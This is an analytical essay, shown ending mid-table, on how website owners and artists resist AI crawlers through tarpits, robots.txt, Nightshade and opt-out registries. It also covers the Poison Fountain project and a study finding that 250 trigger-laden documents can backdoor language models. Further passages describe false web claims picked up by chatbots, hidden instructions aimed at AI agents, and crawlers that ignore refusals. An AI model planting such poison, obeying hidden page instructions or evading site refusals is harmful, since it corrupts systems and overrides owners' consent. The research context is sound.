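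On 17 March 2025, SourceHut (2025) announced that it had put Nepenthes on the parts of the site that drew the most crawler traffic, and warned that some pages might be unusable for people who weren't logged in. A week later it installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before the page loads, and said the matter was closed. In BusinessGhana's *Open source devs are fighting AI crawlers with cleverness and vengeance*, a reprint from TechCrunch, DeVault says that Nepenthes has "a satisfying sense of justice to it" but that Anubis was what worked.

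DeVault opposed AI as such. In his post complaining about the outages, he also begged people to stop using language models and stop making new ones. He still opposed AI when SourceHut closed the matter, so the server load had probably driven the company to a tarpit. This is the best evidence among these cases for a motive effect, since an opponent of AI settled for Anubis, a defence without poison, once it kept his site running. But Anubis stops crawlers whether they obey robots.txt or not. The episode suggests that ending the overload was enough for SourceHut, and obedience would have ended it only if the crawlers' actual operators had obeyed.

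Nagy also began with a practical problem. He told Open Source Security that aggressive crawlers can take a small site offline, and that he had grown tired of it. But he described a "crusade" to make crawler operators' lives a living hell, too. He says he could greatly reduce his server's load by checking for maze addresses first, but doesn't because he wants to keep collecting data on the bots. The documentation of Iocaine 3.5.1 describes it as a way to reduce load, and ends with a call to make AI poisoning the norm so that crawlers "won't have anything to crawl". If crawlers obeyed robots.txt, Nagy's original complaint would be resolved, but someone who wants AI companies to have nothing to train on would probably keep his maze running.

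Aaron B. distinguishes two uses of Nepenthes. A site owner can use it "defensively", to bury the site's real pages among so many false addresses that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or "offensively", to let crawlers take as much junk as they can store. Aaron B. recommends the offensive use to people who "just want to see these AI models burn". If crawlers obeyed robots.txt, defensive users would have little to defend against, but offensive users want the crawlers to come.

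Aaron B.'s motives are closer to those of the offensive users. Stories of overloaded sites prompted the release, including one about Anthropic's crawler hitting the repair company iFixit more than a million times in a day. But Aaron B. also had complaints that no change to a crawler would address. Aaron B. told 404 Media that Nepenthes was an expression of rage at an internet devoted to extracting money and at oligarchs "calling all the shots", and that people had to start causing them "real pain".

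Some people also trap crawlers for fun. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) complains of pointless requests and ignored robots.txt files, but adds that it would be "hilarious" to watch crawlers get stuck in a trap. The site owner took up the hobby in 2021, before AI crawlers were the problem, to target programs that scanned the site for security holes. AI crawlers that obeyed robots.txt might avoid these traps, but the owner would probably keep targeting other programs.

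These statements show little wish for payment. Neither Aaron B. nor Nagy mentions it, and DeVault (2025) writes in *You cannot have our user's data* that SourceHut wouldn't sell its users' data to AI companies even if they offered to pay. Tarpits that make unlicensed crawling expensive enough may still strengthen the bargaining position of publishers who do want to sell.

Nobody seems to have counted how many sites run these tools, and people who write angry posts or give interviews about their traps are probably more hostile than those who install one quietly. AI Labyrinth may well have the most users, since any Cloudflare customer, even on the free plan, can turn it on with a single switch. It is designed to leave crawlers alone if they obey robots.txt. If most tarpits are like this, obeying robots.txt would prevent more of the harm than the statements of Nagy and Aaron B. suggest, but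 the tarpit owners' motives are unknown.

### Server load where crawling is allowed

SourceHut complained about server load before AI crawlers became a problem. DeVault recalls threatening, about two years earlier, to block a Google service that copies programs written in the Go language, because it was downloading terabytes of code from his site all day. SourceHut objected to paying for the same downloads repeatedly. It had no objection to programmers getting the code, and nobody was training a model on it.

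DeVault's proposed terms for crawlers treat server load and AI training separately. Search engines, archives and open-access researchers may collect SourceHut's public data in bulk if they obey robots.txt, identify themselves and keep their requests slow enough not to affect other users. Using the data for training requires explicit permission. A company that honoured only the refusal of training could still crawl too fast while building a search index.

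Site owners can use robots.txt to reduce some of the load from crawlers. DeVault complains that crawlers request pages that take a lot of computation to produce, such as those showing who last changed each line of a program. He can disallow only those pages, and crawlers that follow robots.txt will skip them. Koster intended the standard for this sort of problem in 1994. But a crawler can also overload a site by requesting permitted pages too fast.

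Requests to slow down seem to work less well than refusals. Nagy says crawlers that identify themselves as OpenAI's or Anthropic's usually don't return in disguise when he sends them errors, but they come back the next second if he replies that they have sent too many requests and should wait. At Duke, Kim and colleagues asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests. Crawlers that collect data for AI scored 0.560 for compliance, against 0.771 when robots.txt banned them from the whole site. The true difference may be larger, because the scoring gives obedient crawlers little weight under a full ban.

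A company can therefore honour every refusal and still give site owners a reason to set traps. The poster corbet, who writes for the Linux news site LWN, expected to need "some sort of active defenses just to keep the site online", and another user recommended Nepenthes or Iocaine.

Some site owners could reduce crawler traffic with a robots.txt refusal they haven't tried. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* names Meta's and Anthropic's bots as that week's worst offenders, but mentions a robots.txt rule only for pages that security scanners were requesting. Both companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt on the test sites that Liu and colleagues built, so if the bots really were Meta's and Anthropic's, a few lines in the file might have stopped most of the requests. An owner who wants her site's content in AI systems can't block the crawlers this way, and needs them to slow down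 instead.

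## Artists, opt-out requests and Nightshade

The programmers who set tarpits run their own servers and can edit robots.txt. Most artists can't edit that file, because they post their work on portfolio sites and social networks that somebody else runs. An artist who objects strongly to AI training may therefore have no standard way to refuse it. She can still alter her pictures before posting them, using free programs such as Glaze and Nightshade.

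### What artists know about refusing

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. They recruited them through artists' networks, such as private Discord channels and social media groups, and asked them to pass the survey on. About two thirds called themselves professional artists, 87% earned money from their art, and more than half lived in North America. Recruiting this way favours artists who already discuss AI with one another. Two of the researchers, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, helped create Glaze and Nightshade, so the sample may well over-represent users of those tools.

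Of the 203 artists, 119 (59%) had never heard of robots.txt. Of these 119, about 75% said after reading a short explanation that they would probably use it, but 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. They mentioned the money to be made from scraped data, the companies' record so far and the lack of legal enforcement. One artist asked, if copyright doesn't stop the companies, "why would a polite notice on a website?" The 77% excludes artists who already knew about robots.txt, who may have felt differently.

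More than 97% of the artists wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their work. Their usual reasons were that they wanted to protect it, had not consented to its use and had not been paid.

Most of the artists surveyed, 169 in all, had already taken steps against AI-generated art. Of those, 71%, or about 120, used Glaze, which changes a picture slightly so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Only 84 artists had heard of robots.txt, the best-known refusal signal, before the survey, so at least 36 Glaze users took up the tool without knowing about robots.txt. They may have refused in some other way, such as a note on their profile, but they can't have been reacting to a company that ignored their robots.txt.

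Other artists posted less, posted at lower resolution or used Nightshade. Some moved from platforms that did little against AI crawlers to ones that did more, for example from Instagram to Cara. These moves are some evidence that a credible refusal matters to artists, because they lose part of their audience when they switch.

Honouring these artists' refusals would not resolve their worry about job security, though. Over 79% expected AI art to affect it at least moderately, and an illustrator can still lose commissions to a model trained entirely on other people's pictures.

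### Refusing on somebody else's website

Artists who know about robots.txt often don't use it. Of the 38 surveyed artists who had a personal website and already knew about the file, 27 had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over what the file contained.

Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites, which they took from the member lists of two American artists' associations. Most of these sites used one of eight hosting services, and only two of the eight let an artist disallow AI crawlers:

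| Hosting service | Can the artist disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt? | Sites that disallow any |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | yes, with a button | 17% |
| Wix (paid) | yes, by editing the file | 0% |
| ArtStation, Wix (free), Adobe Portfolio, Weebly, Shopify | no | 0% |
| Carbonmade | no, the company does it for everyone | 100% |

Even on Squarespace, where refusing takes one click, only 49 of 293 artists had done it. The researchers suspect that many artists don't know about the option or don't understand it. Hingle (2026), in *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use*, blames tools that are hard to reach. The survey may also overstate demand, because people readily say they would use something and then never get round to it.

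The Squarespace button could also create grievances. The text beside it reads "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the button only adds ten crawler names to robots.txt. An artist who clicks it and later finds her work in a training set may conclude that OpenAI or Anthropic ignored her, when a crawler that doesn't obey the file took the picture or a company copied it from another site.

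Carbonmade disallows GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot on every customer's site. This gives companies that obey it the full benefit of the avoidance effect, even if no artist on Carbonmade has heard of robots.txt. But it can do little to produce the motive effect, because an artist who doesn't know that her host refused on her behalf has no reason to be pleased when a company complies.

### How Nightshade works

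A text-to-image model learns to associate words with images by training on captioned pictures. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed nearly 20% of the training set to be poisoned, which is impractical when the set holds billions of pictures. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed that only a small fraction of those pictures show any particular subject. An attacker who targets one subject therefore has to counteract only the genuine pictures of that subject.

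Nightshade makes small changes to a picture so that people still see what the artist drew but a model picks up features of something else. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* gives the example of pictures of cars that look like cows to a model. If enough of them enter the training data with the caption "car", the model learns that cars have four legs and a tail. According to University of Chicago Magazine, Glaze works in a similar way on style instead of subject. It mainly protects the artist who uses it from imitation. Nightshade is meant to damage the model for everyone who asks it for a car, so it fits the definition of sabotage much better than Glaze.

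In the 2023 experiments, Shan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, then a recent model from Stability AI. The damage also spread to related subjects. These results came from the researchers' own training runs on models that are now about three years old, so the number is weak evidence of how many pictures it would take to damage a current model.

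Shan told The Markup (2023) that Nightshade does nothing about pictures that companies have already collected. MediaNama (2024) reported at the tool's release that its changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and that its developers warned AI companies would probably find ways around it.

### Detecting and removing the changes

The next year, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, presented a program that detects altered pictures and subtracts the changes. It learns what the changes look like from publicly available poisoned examples. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which ran Glaze and Nightshade pictures through LightShed, describes how the program suppresses what the picture shows and amplifies the pattern that the tool added. LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98%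 accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student.

If LightShed misses two in every 10,000 poisoned pictures, and 100 have to get through to corrupt a model's pictures of one subject, artists would have to post roughly 500,000 poisoned pictures of that subject instead of 100. A new version of Nightshade might escape detection for a while, but anyone can download that version too and use it to make new examples for training a detector.

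*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes a more general weakness of protective changes to pictures. The artist has to design the changes around a particular model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then publish the picture without knowing how somebody will try to remove them or which model they will use. The paper also cites earlier work in which ordinary JPEG compression got past some protections. The paper is about protection against AI editing and imitation, so the findings may not fully apply to Nightshade.

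If a company detects a poisoned picture and discards it, the artist gets what an honoured refusal would have given her. If it instead cleans the picture and trains on it, she gets nothing, and the company has put extra effort into using work she tried to protect.

### Whom the poison reaches

Nightshade's makers distrust opt-out lists and want the tool to push companies into buying licences rather than break models. Shan told The Markup that it could give companies and artists an incentive to work together. This works only if the threat is real. In InformationWeek's *A Lesson in Nightshade and Defenses Against GenAI Content Abuses*, Zhao says that once enough poisoned samples add up, "models start to break down".

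Nightshade's creator has also compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The hot sauce affects only the thief, but whether Nightshade is as selective depends on where the picture ends up, because the refusal is usually stored on the original site's server and doesn't travel with copies of the poisoned picture.

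If an artist posts pictures treated with Nightshade on her own site and disallows AI crawlers there, a company that obeys the rule never copies them from that site. This is conditional sabotage, like a tarpit behind a disallow rule. But if she posts the same pictures on a host that offers no way to refuse, an obedient crawler finds no rule against copying them and copies them. The same happens when a fan reposts her pictures on a site that allows crawlers. A company could therefore honour every refusal it found and still train on poisoned pictures.

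A visible label would solve much of this problem, since it would travel with the picture and warn off anyone willing to respect it. The University of Chicago team advises against it. In its guide, the team writes that marking a picture as treated "will almost certainly ensure that it fails its purpose", because trainers would filter it out. That result should suit artists who only want to keep their work out of training. The advice makes sense only if the purpose is to make unlicensed data risky in general, so that companies can't remove the treated pictures and train on the rest.

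The design therefore suits promoting licences better than punishing companies that disregard refusals. A company that trains only on licensed pictures is mostly safe from Nightshade, but one that respects opt-outs and uses everything else without a licence is still exposed to artists who haven't opted out, including the many who can't.

### Have I Been Trained and ai.txt

Spawning, the company behind ai.txt, tried to give artists a way to refuse AI training that didn't depend on the sites hosting their pictures. On its website Have I Been Trained, anyone could search LAION-5B, the collection Stability AI drew on to train Stable Diffusion, and add their own pictures to a Do Not Train Registry. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* calls the registry one of the few ways to opt out pictures that somebody else hosts.

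Robots.txt doesn't do the job for LAION-5B, which is a table of billions of picture addresses with captions, compiled largely from pages that Common Crawl had collected. Developers training a model download each picture from its address. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that robots.txt comes into play when somebody compiles the table, but the downloading program usually doesn't read it. An artist who adds a refusal afterwards is too late, because her addresses are already in the table. The surveyed artists therefore had more reason to distrust robots.txt for models of this kind than GPTBot's and ClaudeBot's compliance with it would suggest.

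Like ai.txt, the registry takes effect at the moment of download, when the program checks whether the registry lists the picture's address. Spawning also designed ai.txt to count as a reservation of rights under European copyright law.

Reposts remained a problem for both ai.txt and the registry. Spawning acknowledges that an ai.txt file doesn't cover copies on sites the artist doesn't control. The registry could cover them, but it records addresses, so every copy needs its own entry. Spawning said it automatically opted out exact duplicates and was working on better detection, but cropped or resized copies could presumably still be missed.

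Stability AI was the main company to promise to honour the registry. By March 2023 the registry covered about 80 million works, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). People had opted out only about 40,000 of these individually, and the rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as the picture agency Shutterstock. In a statement to the US House of Representatives that May, Stability AI (2023) repeated that it would honour the requests in upcoming releases.

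Stability AI apparently kept the promise. When it announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reported that this model and Stable Cascade had been trained without the pictures in the registry. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the widely used free licences, also writes that Stability AI took these signals into account. However, Spawning had an interest in announcing a success, and an artist can't tell from a finished model whether her picture was left out.

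The Decoder pointed out that the 80 million works made up only about 3% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion drew on. Leaving them out barely changes the training data as a whole, but Nightshade attacks one subject at a time, and the composition effect could be much larger for some subjects. Suppose 100 of 5,000 pictures of castles are poisoned. If the owners of 2,500 clean ones opt out and the poisoners don't, the poisoned share doubles from 2% to 4%.

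Spawning expected other large developers to follow Stability AI. It later complained that Google and Meta had begun to set up their own procedures, which would leave artists to refuse each company separately. Website owners were also slow to adopt ai.txt. */ai.txt*, a count by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found the file at only 4 of 502 publishers. Competition from other methods may be one reason, since publishers have at least ten ways to refuse AI training, according to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. The registry itself seems to have stalled. Data Licenses' *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* describes the registry's public site as under maintenance, with the latest update in September 2025.

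In June 2026, the actress Cate Blanchett and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, launched the free Human Consent Registry (Stanciuc, 2026, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*). People can use it to allow, prohibit or set terms for AI uses of their work and identity, according to the Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*. Like Spawning's older registry, it depends on AI companies deciding to read it.

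### Did the registry reduce demand for Nightshade?

Stability AI's promise to take opt-outs into account didn't prevent a rush for Nightshade. The tool came out in January 2024, more than a year after the company first made that promise, and was downloaded about 250,000 times in five days, Zhao told InformationWeek. By March 2023, at most 40,000 people had opted out works individually, and probably far fewer, since one artist may register many pictures. Nightshade was downloaded far more times than that, though some people surely downloaded it only out of curiosity.

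When Nightshade was released, artists had only Stability AI's promise to honour opt-outs, which is weaker than an honoured refusal. The company's announcement that it had kept its word came about a month later. Measuring the announcement's effect would require figures on how many artists were using Nightshade before and after it. Nobody appears to have published such figures, and download counts can't replace them because people can keep using a program they downloaded once.

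Even if honouring opt-outs greatly weakened artists' motive for sabotage, the effect might not have shown up. Stability AI was one of many developers, and its older models, trained before the opt-outs, remained in circulation. Most of the 80 million refusals came from platforms and agencies, so many artists may not have known that their work was in the registry.

Some artists would also consider an honoured opt-out unfair. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* argues that opt-outs let developers shift burdens onto other people. An artist has to search for her pictures and register them herself. When the music library AudioSparx offered its members an opt-out from a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% took it, according to *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. Such low take-up is hard to interpret, because some members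 may have missed the offer and others may have been content with the deal.

The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that she would keep using Glaze and Nightshade for as long as she could because "it's the best solution we have now". It sounds as if she might accept a better one. Zhao and his colleague Heather Zheng, who work on the tools, told the magazine that protecting artists in the long run would take clearer copyright law and new legislation.

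The registry could have protected Stability AI from Nightshade by keeping poisoned pictures out of its training data, even if it changed no artist's mind, but it covered few of those pictures. Artists could search for work to register in LAION-5B, which dates from 2022 and so didn't include new pictures that they treated and posted in 2024. They could still register those through Spawning's browser extension or by opting out a whole website. If they didn't, a developer that honoured the registry would have skipped their old, harmless pictures but could still have downloaded the poisoned ones.

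## Poison Fountain and sabotage by opponents of AI

Unlike Nightshade's makers, who want AI companies to buy licences, the people behind Poison Fountain want AI systems to malfunction. They ask website owners to pass AI crawlers an endless supply of faulty code and text, in the hope that companies will train on it. Futurism reported the project's launch in January 2026, although *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to December 2025.

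On its website, the group agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". It says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source inside the project told the tech news site The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. Futurism, which reported on the interview, gives no other evidence for the claim and doesn't say how many members the group has.

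The service generates a new response to every request, so AI companies can't just recognise and delete a fixed file. In *Poison Fountain*, atomic128's thread on the forum Hacker News, one commenter posted a sample that calculates how large the Earth looks from a Starlink satellite. It looks like ordinary, well-documented code, but it gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 km (the real figure is about 6,371) and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026. Three team members checked 322 by hand and found at least one error in 68%, such as broken logic, a false fact or a misused programming function. They found nothing wrong with the rest, so some of the poison may be harmless.

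### Size and take-up

Poison Fountain was still running in August 2026, but it seems to be small. Its developer created a Reddit group for it in February, announced 11 new versions by June, and wrote 53.6% of the group's posts whose author is known. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of poisoning depends on a few developers who maintain a shared service, while most other participants promote it, discuss it or doubt it.

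Opponents of AI on Reddit discuss other tools much more than Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026, and identified 3,312 that discussed or proposed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning, a category that leaves out most posts about Nightshade. Poison Fountain came up in 64 posts and Nightshade in 465, though Nightshade had been available for about two years longer.

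Nobody seems to have counted the site owners who take part. The nearest thing to a count comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched the web archive Common Crawl for eight web addresses that Reddit users had publicly named as serving junk or poison. From January to June 2026, the archive stored 14 pages of Poison Fountain output, all from the developer's own server. One of the eight addresses belonged to an independent site running Poison Fountain, and the archive had no record of it.

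This search would have missed owners who joined quietly. It would also have missed any who used robots.txt to keep Common Crawl out, since its crawler obeyed the file when Liu and colleagues tested it. AI companies may have collected more of the poison with their own crawlers, but they don't publish what they store.

The risks of taking part probably put off casual supporters. A Hacker News commenter warned that site owners who pass on whatever somebody else's server sends could host material that nobody wants on their site. Another expected Google to drop participating sites from its search results.

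### What the group wants and why others might help

Honouring refusals would not meet any of the group's demands, because it objects to the models themselves, regardless of whose pages they learn from. The group also does not expect regulation alone to solve the problem. The project's source told The Register that nobody could stop the technology now that it had spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons".

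Obedient crawlers would hinder the group, because the project works only if crawlers collect the poison. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer's server returns generated text for every address, including robots.txt. A crawler that requests that file gets more poison and finds no refusal to obey. At a participating site, as with Iocaine, a real robots.txt rule keeps obedient crawlers away from the poison.

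Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning to civil disobedience and workplace sabotage, citing the Alabama bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The boycotters had a demand that a court could grant, and they stopped once it did. A site owner who poisons crawlers because they ignored her robots.txt also has a demand that somebody could grant. The comparison fits Poison Fountain less well, because no AI company could meet its demand without ceasing to be an AI company.

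But the group needs help from people who may not share its aims. AI companies can easily avoid one well-known server, so the poison has to come from many ordinary websites. People in atomic128's thread had various reasons for liking the idea. One complained that crawlers repeatedly fetch the same unchanging pages and drive up bandwidth bills. Another thought the target was companies that scrape indiscriminately, and didn't consider this sabotage of AI research. Others were closer to the group's position, including one who hoped that making AI worse for a while would buy time for "a real action".

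The commenter samrus read the project as a way to make companies pay. Companies that "play nice and pay people for their data" would get real data, while those that steal it would get poison. Another user replied that the project's website didn't read like that at all. That seems right, because the two sentences that set out the project's purpose mention neither payment nor consent. But samrus may still have described why some site owners would join.

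Honoured refusals might therefore shrink Poison Fountain without changing its founders' minds. Website owners who joined because of bandwidth bills or unpaid copying would have less reason to spread the poison if crawlers stayed away when asked, but owners who oppose AI would continue. Nobody has surveyed the participants, so the size of each group is unknown. Because joining carries risks, most of those who remain may already be committed opponents of AI.

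Toxic posts don't help much with that guess. Zhang and colleagues found that communities whose toxic posts mostly attack AI's supporters also talk more about altered images, poisoning and tarpits. But within a community, members who post about actions against AI are less likely than others to post anything toxic, after adjusting for how much they post.

### The October 2025 poisoning study

Three months before Futurism reported the launch, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that one kind of poisoning was much easier than researchers had assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, describes how the team trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They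 normally trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains the trigger. The intended behaviour here was to write gibberish after the trigger.

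The team tested for the backdoor by measuring perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. It counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the tokens. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens, so the attack still worked in the largest model with a poisoned share more than 20 times lower. A company therefore can't rely on more clean data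 to dilute this kind of poison.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that getting a mid-sized model to produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

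### Why general damage is harder

Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and the 250-document result is weak evidence that it can. On the day of the thread, a Hacker News commenter noticed that this differs from pursuing a specific objective, and asked how poison that keeps changing could achieve one.

A trigger phrase probably needs so few examples because it appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean text teaches the model a different response to it. Faulty code has to compete with correct code, since a model trained on one program with the wrong radius for the Earth will also encounter the right figure many times. Poison Fountain's errors also vary from one response to the next, so they may not teach the model anything consistently false, whereas Nightshade's pictures all shift the model's depiction of a subject in the same direction.

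Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training data was poisoned, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law:

```
Δ ≈ C × ε^a
```

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity. If Δ is 0.02, the poisoned model's perplexity is 2% higher than the clean model's. C and a were fitted to the results, and both depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

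The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as poison becomes rarer. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a should be 2. Training on clean data brings a model to a point of minimum error, where small changes in any direction barely raise the error. A little poison moves the model a distance proportional to the poisoned share, and the error rises with the square of that distance. In their experiments a wasn't a whole number, and they spend most of the paper trying to explain why. But for any positive a, the damage depends on the poisoned share, so adding clean data reduces the damage.

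Poison Fountain's known output is tiny compared with the training data for AI models. Zhang and colleagues searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set, and found one page of tarpit text. FineWeb's data ends before Poison Fountain began, but the 14 archived pages of Poison Fountain's output would make up only about one in 32 million documents if they were added to those searched.

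Halder and colleagues plot curves for random poisoning, and faulty code might follow a different curve. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on Poison Fountain's output, so they did not test its effect on a model.

### What data filters remove

AI developers filter web pages before training on them, and several people in atomic128's thread expected those filters to catch the poison easily. Zhang and colleagues tested this on published filters, starting with the ones used for StarCoder2, an openly released model for writing code. StarCoder2's filters passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code was faulty, both before and after filtering. The filters check whether code is well formed but not whether it does what it is meant to do.

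For prose, the result depended on which filters the team used. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed three public sets of filters:

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |

DCLM's filters removed nearly all of the poison and nearly all of the genuine documentation. FineWeb's filters passed a larger share of the poison than of the genuine documentation. Most of the rejected poison broke a rule about how many words must contain a letter, which also excludes a lot of legitimate technical writing. The web pages did badly partly because most weren't in English.

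One commenter suggested asking a small language model whether each page made sense. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with six models, giving them the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the human checkers scored 0.92 with one another, while the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

AI companies' private filters may do better. A commenter in the thread said large companies train small trial models to find out whether new data improves performance, which would test whether a page is useful as well as how it looks. Zhang and colleagues recommend running programs, checking that the functions they call exist, and verifying factual claims. They also suggest using public posts that name poisoned sites, since Poison Fountain's supporters discuss the project where AI companies can read it.

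Another commenter imagined the AI companies replying "Thanks for the free work" and using the poison to improve their filters. Foerster and colleagues did much the same with Nightshade, training LightShed on publicly available examples. Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model.

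Refusals offer little protection if somebody copies the poison to another site. StarCoder2 learned from code repositories, so faulty code on a web page wouldn't normally have reached it. But Zhang and colleagues mention a program that already uploads poisoned code to GitHub automatically. As with reposted pictures, a robots.txt file on the saboteur's own website doesn't cover those copies.

### Poisoned comments and later training

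An opponent of AI who has no website can still spread poison by posting comments on other people's sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They edited stored copies of web pages to avoid putting poison on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so somebody would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a training set.

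Honouring refusals helps even when the saboteur isn't the one refusing. If a forum's owner refuses to allow AI training and an AI company complies, the company leaves out the whole forum, including any poisoned text that strangers have posted there. A determined saboteur could switch to forums that allow training.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one in the October 2025 study, but kept about two thirds of planted false claims. Poison Fountain's false statements might therefore survive rewriting better than a gibberish backdoor.

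After learning from web text, a model is normally trained further to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor survives this further training, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as evidence that it does. Souly and colleagues did find that a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text.

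Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then trained the models further on ordinary chat and safety examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. If larger models keep even less, ordinary chat training may remove much of what saboteurs achieve, but today's leading models are far larger than any in this experiment.

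### False stories that reach chatbots through search

Saboteurs can get results much faster by targeting the web pages a chatbot looks up. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among tech reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, because a company can't train and release a new model that quickly.

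AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a similar case on Reddit. Members of a group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story for a time. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because it was "clearly satire".

Honouring a refusal of training would not have prevented either incident, because both systems apparently used the pages while answering questions, not during training. Honouring a refusal that covered search could have kept the stories out of the answers, but the people who wrote the stories wanted AI systems to read them and had no reason to refuse.

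## Hidden instructions against AI agents

Refusing AI training doesn't keep out the fetchers and agents that visit a site on a user's behalf, and many of these don't have to obey any refusal signal. Some site owners therefore hide instructions to AI systems in their pages. Some owners ask the system to leave the content alone, while others tell it to produce nonsense.

### What the companies promise

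OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt tags to all three programs it listed until December 2025, when the company dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. The new version mentions only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, and OpenAI's current page matches this account. Before the change, Liu and colleagues, and later Cloudflare in a test for *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, had found that ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt.

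Perplexity has also changed its position. It once let users get a summary of a page that robots.txt blocked, but switched this off "to prevent misuse", according to an older Perplexity support page. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity now says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt because a user has asked for the page.

Since March 2026, Google-Agent, which runs on Google's servers, has been among the fetchers that generally ignore robots.txt. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* explains that Googlebot, by contrast, always obeys robots.txt when it crawls automatically.

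Anthropic says that all three of its crawlers and fetchers honour robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages when people ask Claude questions. It deals separately with Claude-Agent, which Known Agents' *What is Claude-Web?* describes as a cloud browser that completes multi-step tasks.

| Program | Company | Purpose | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | fetches pages for users | rules may not apply |
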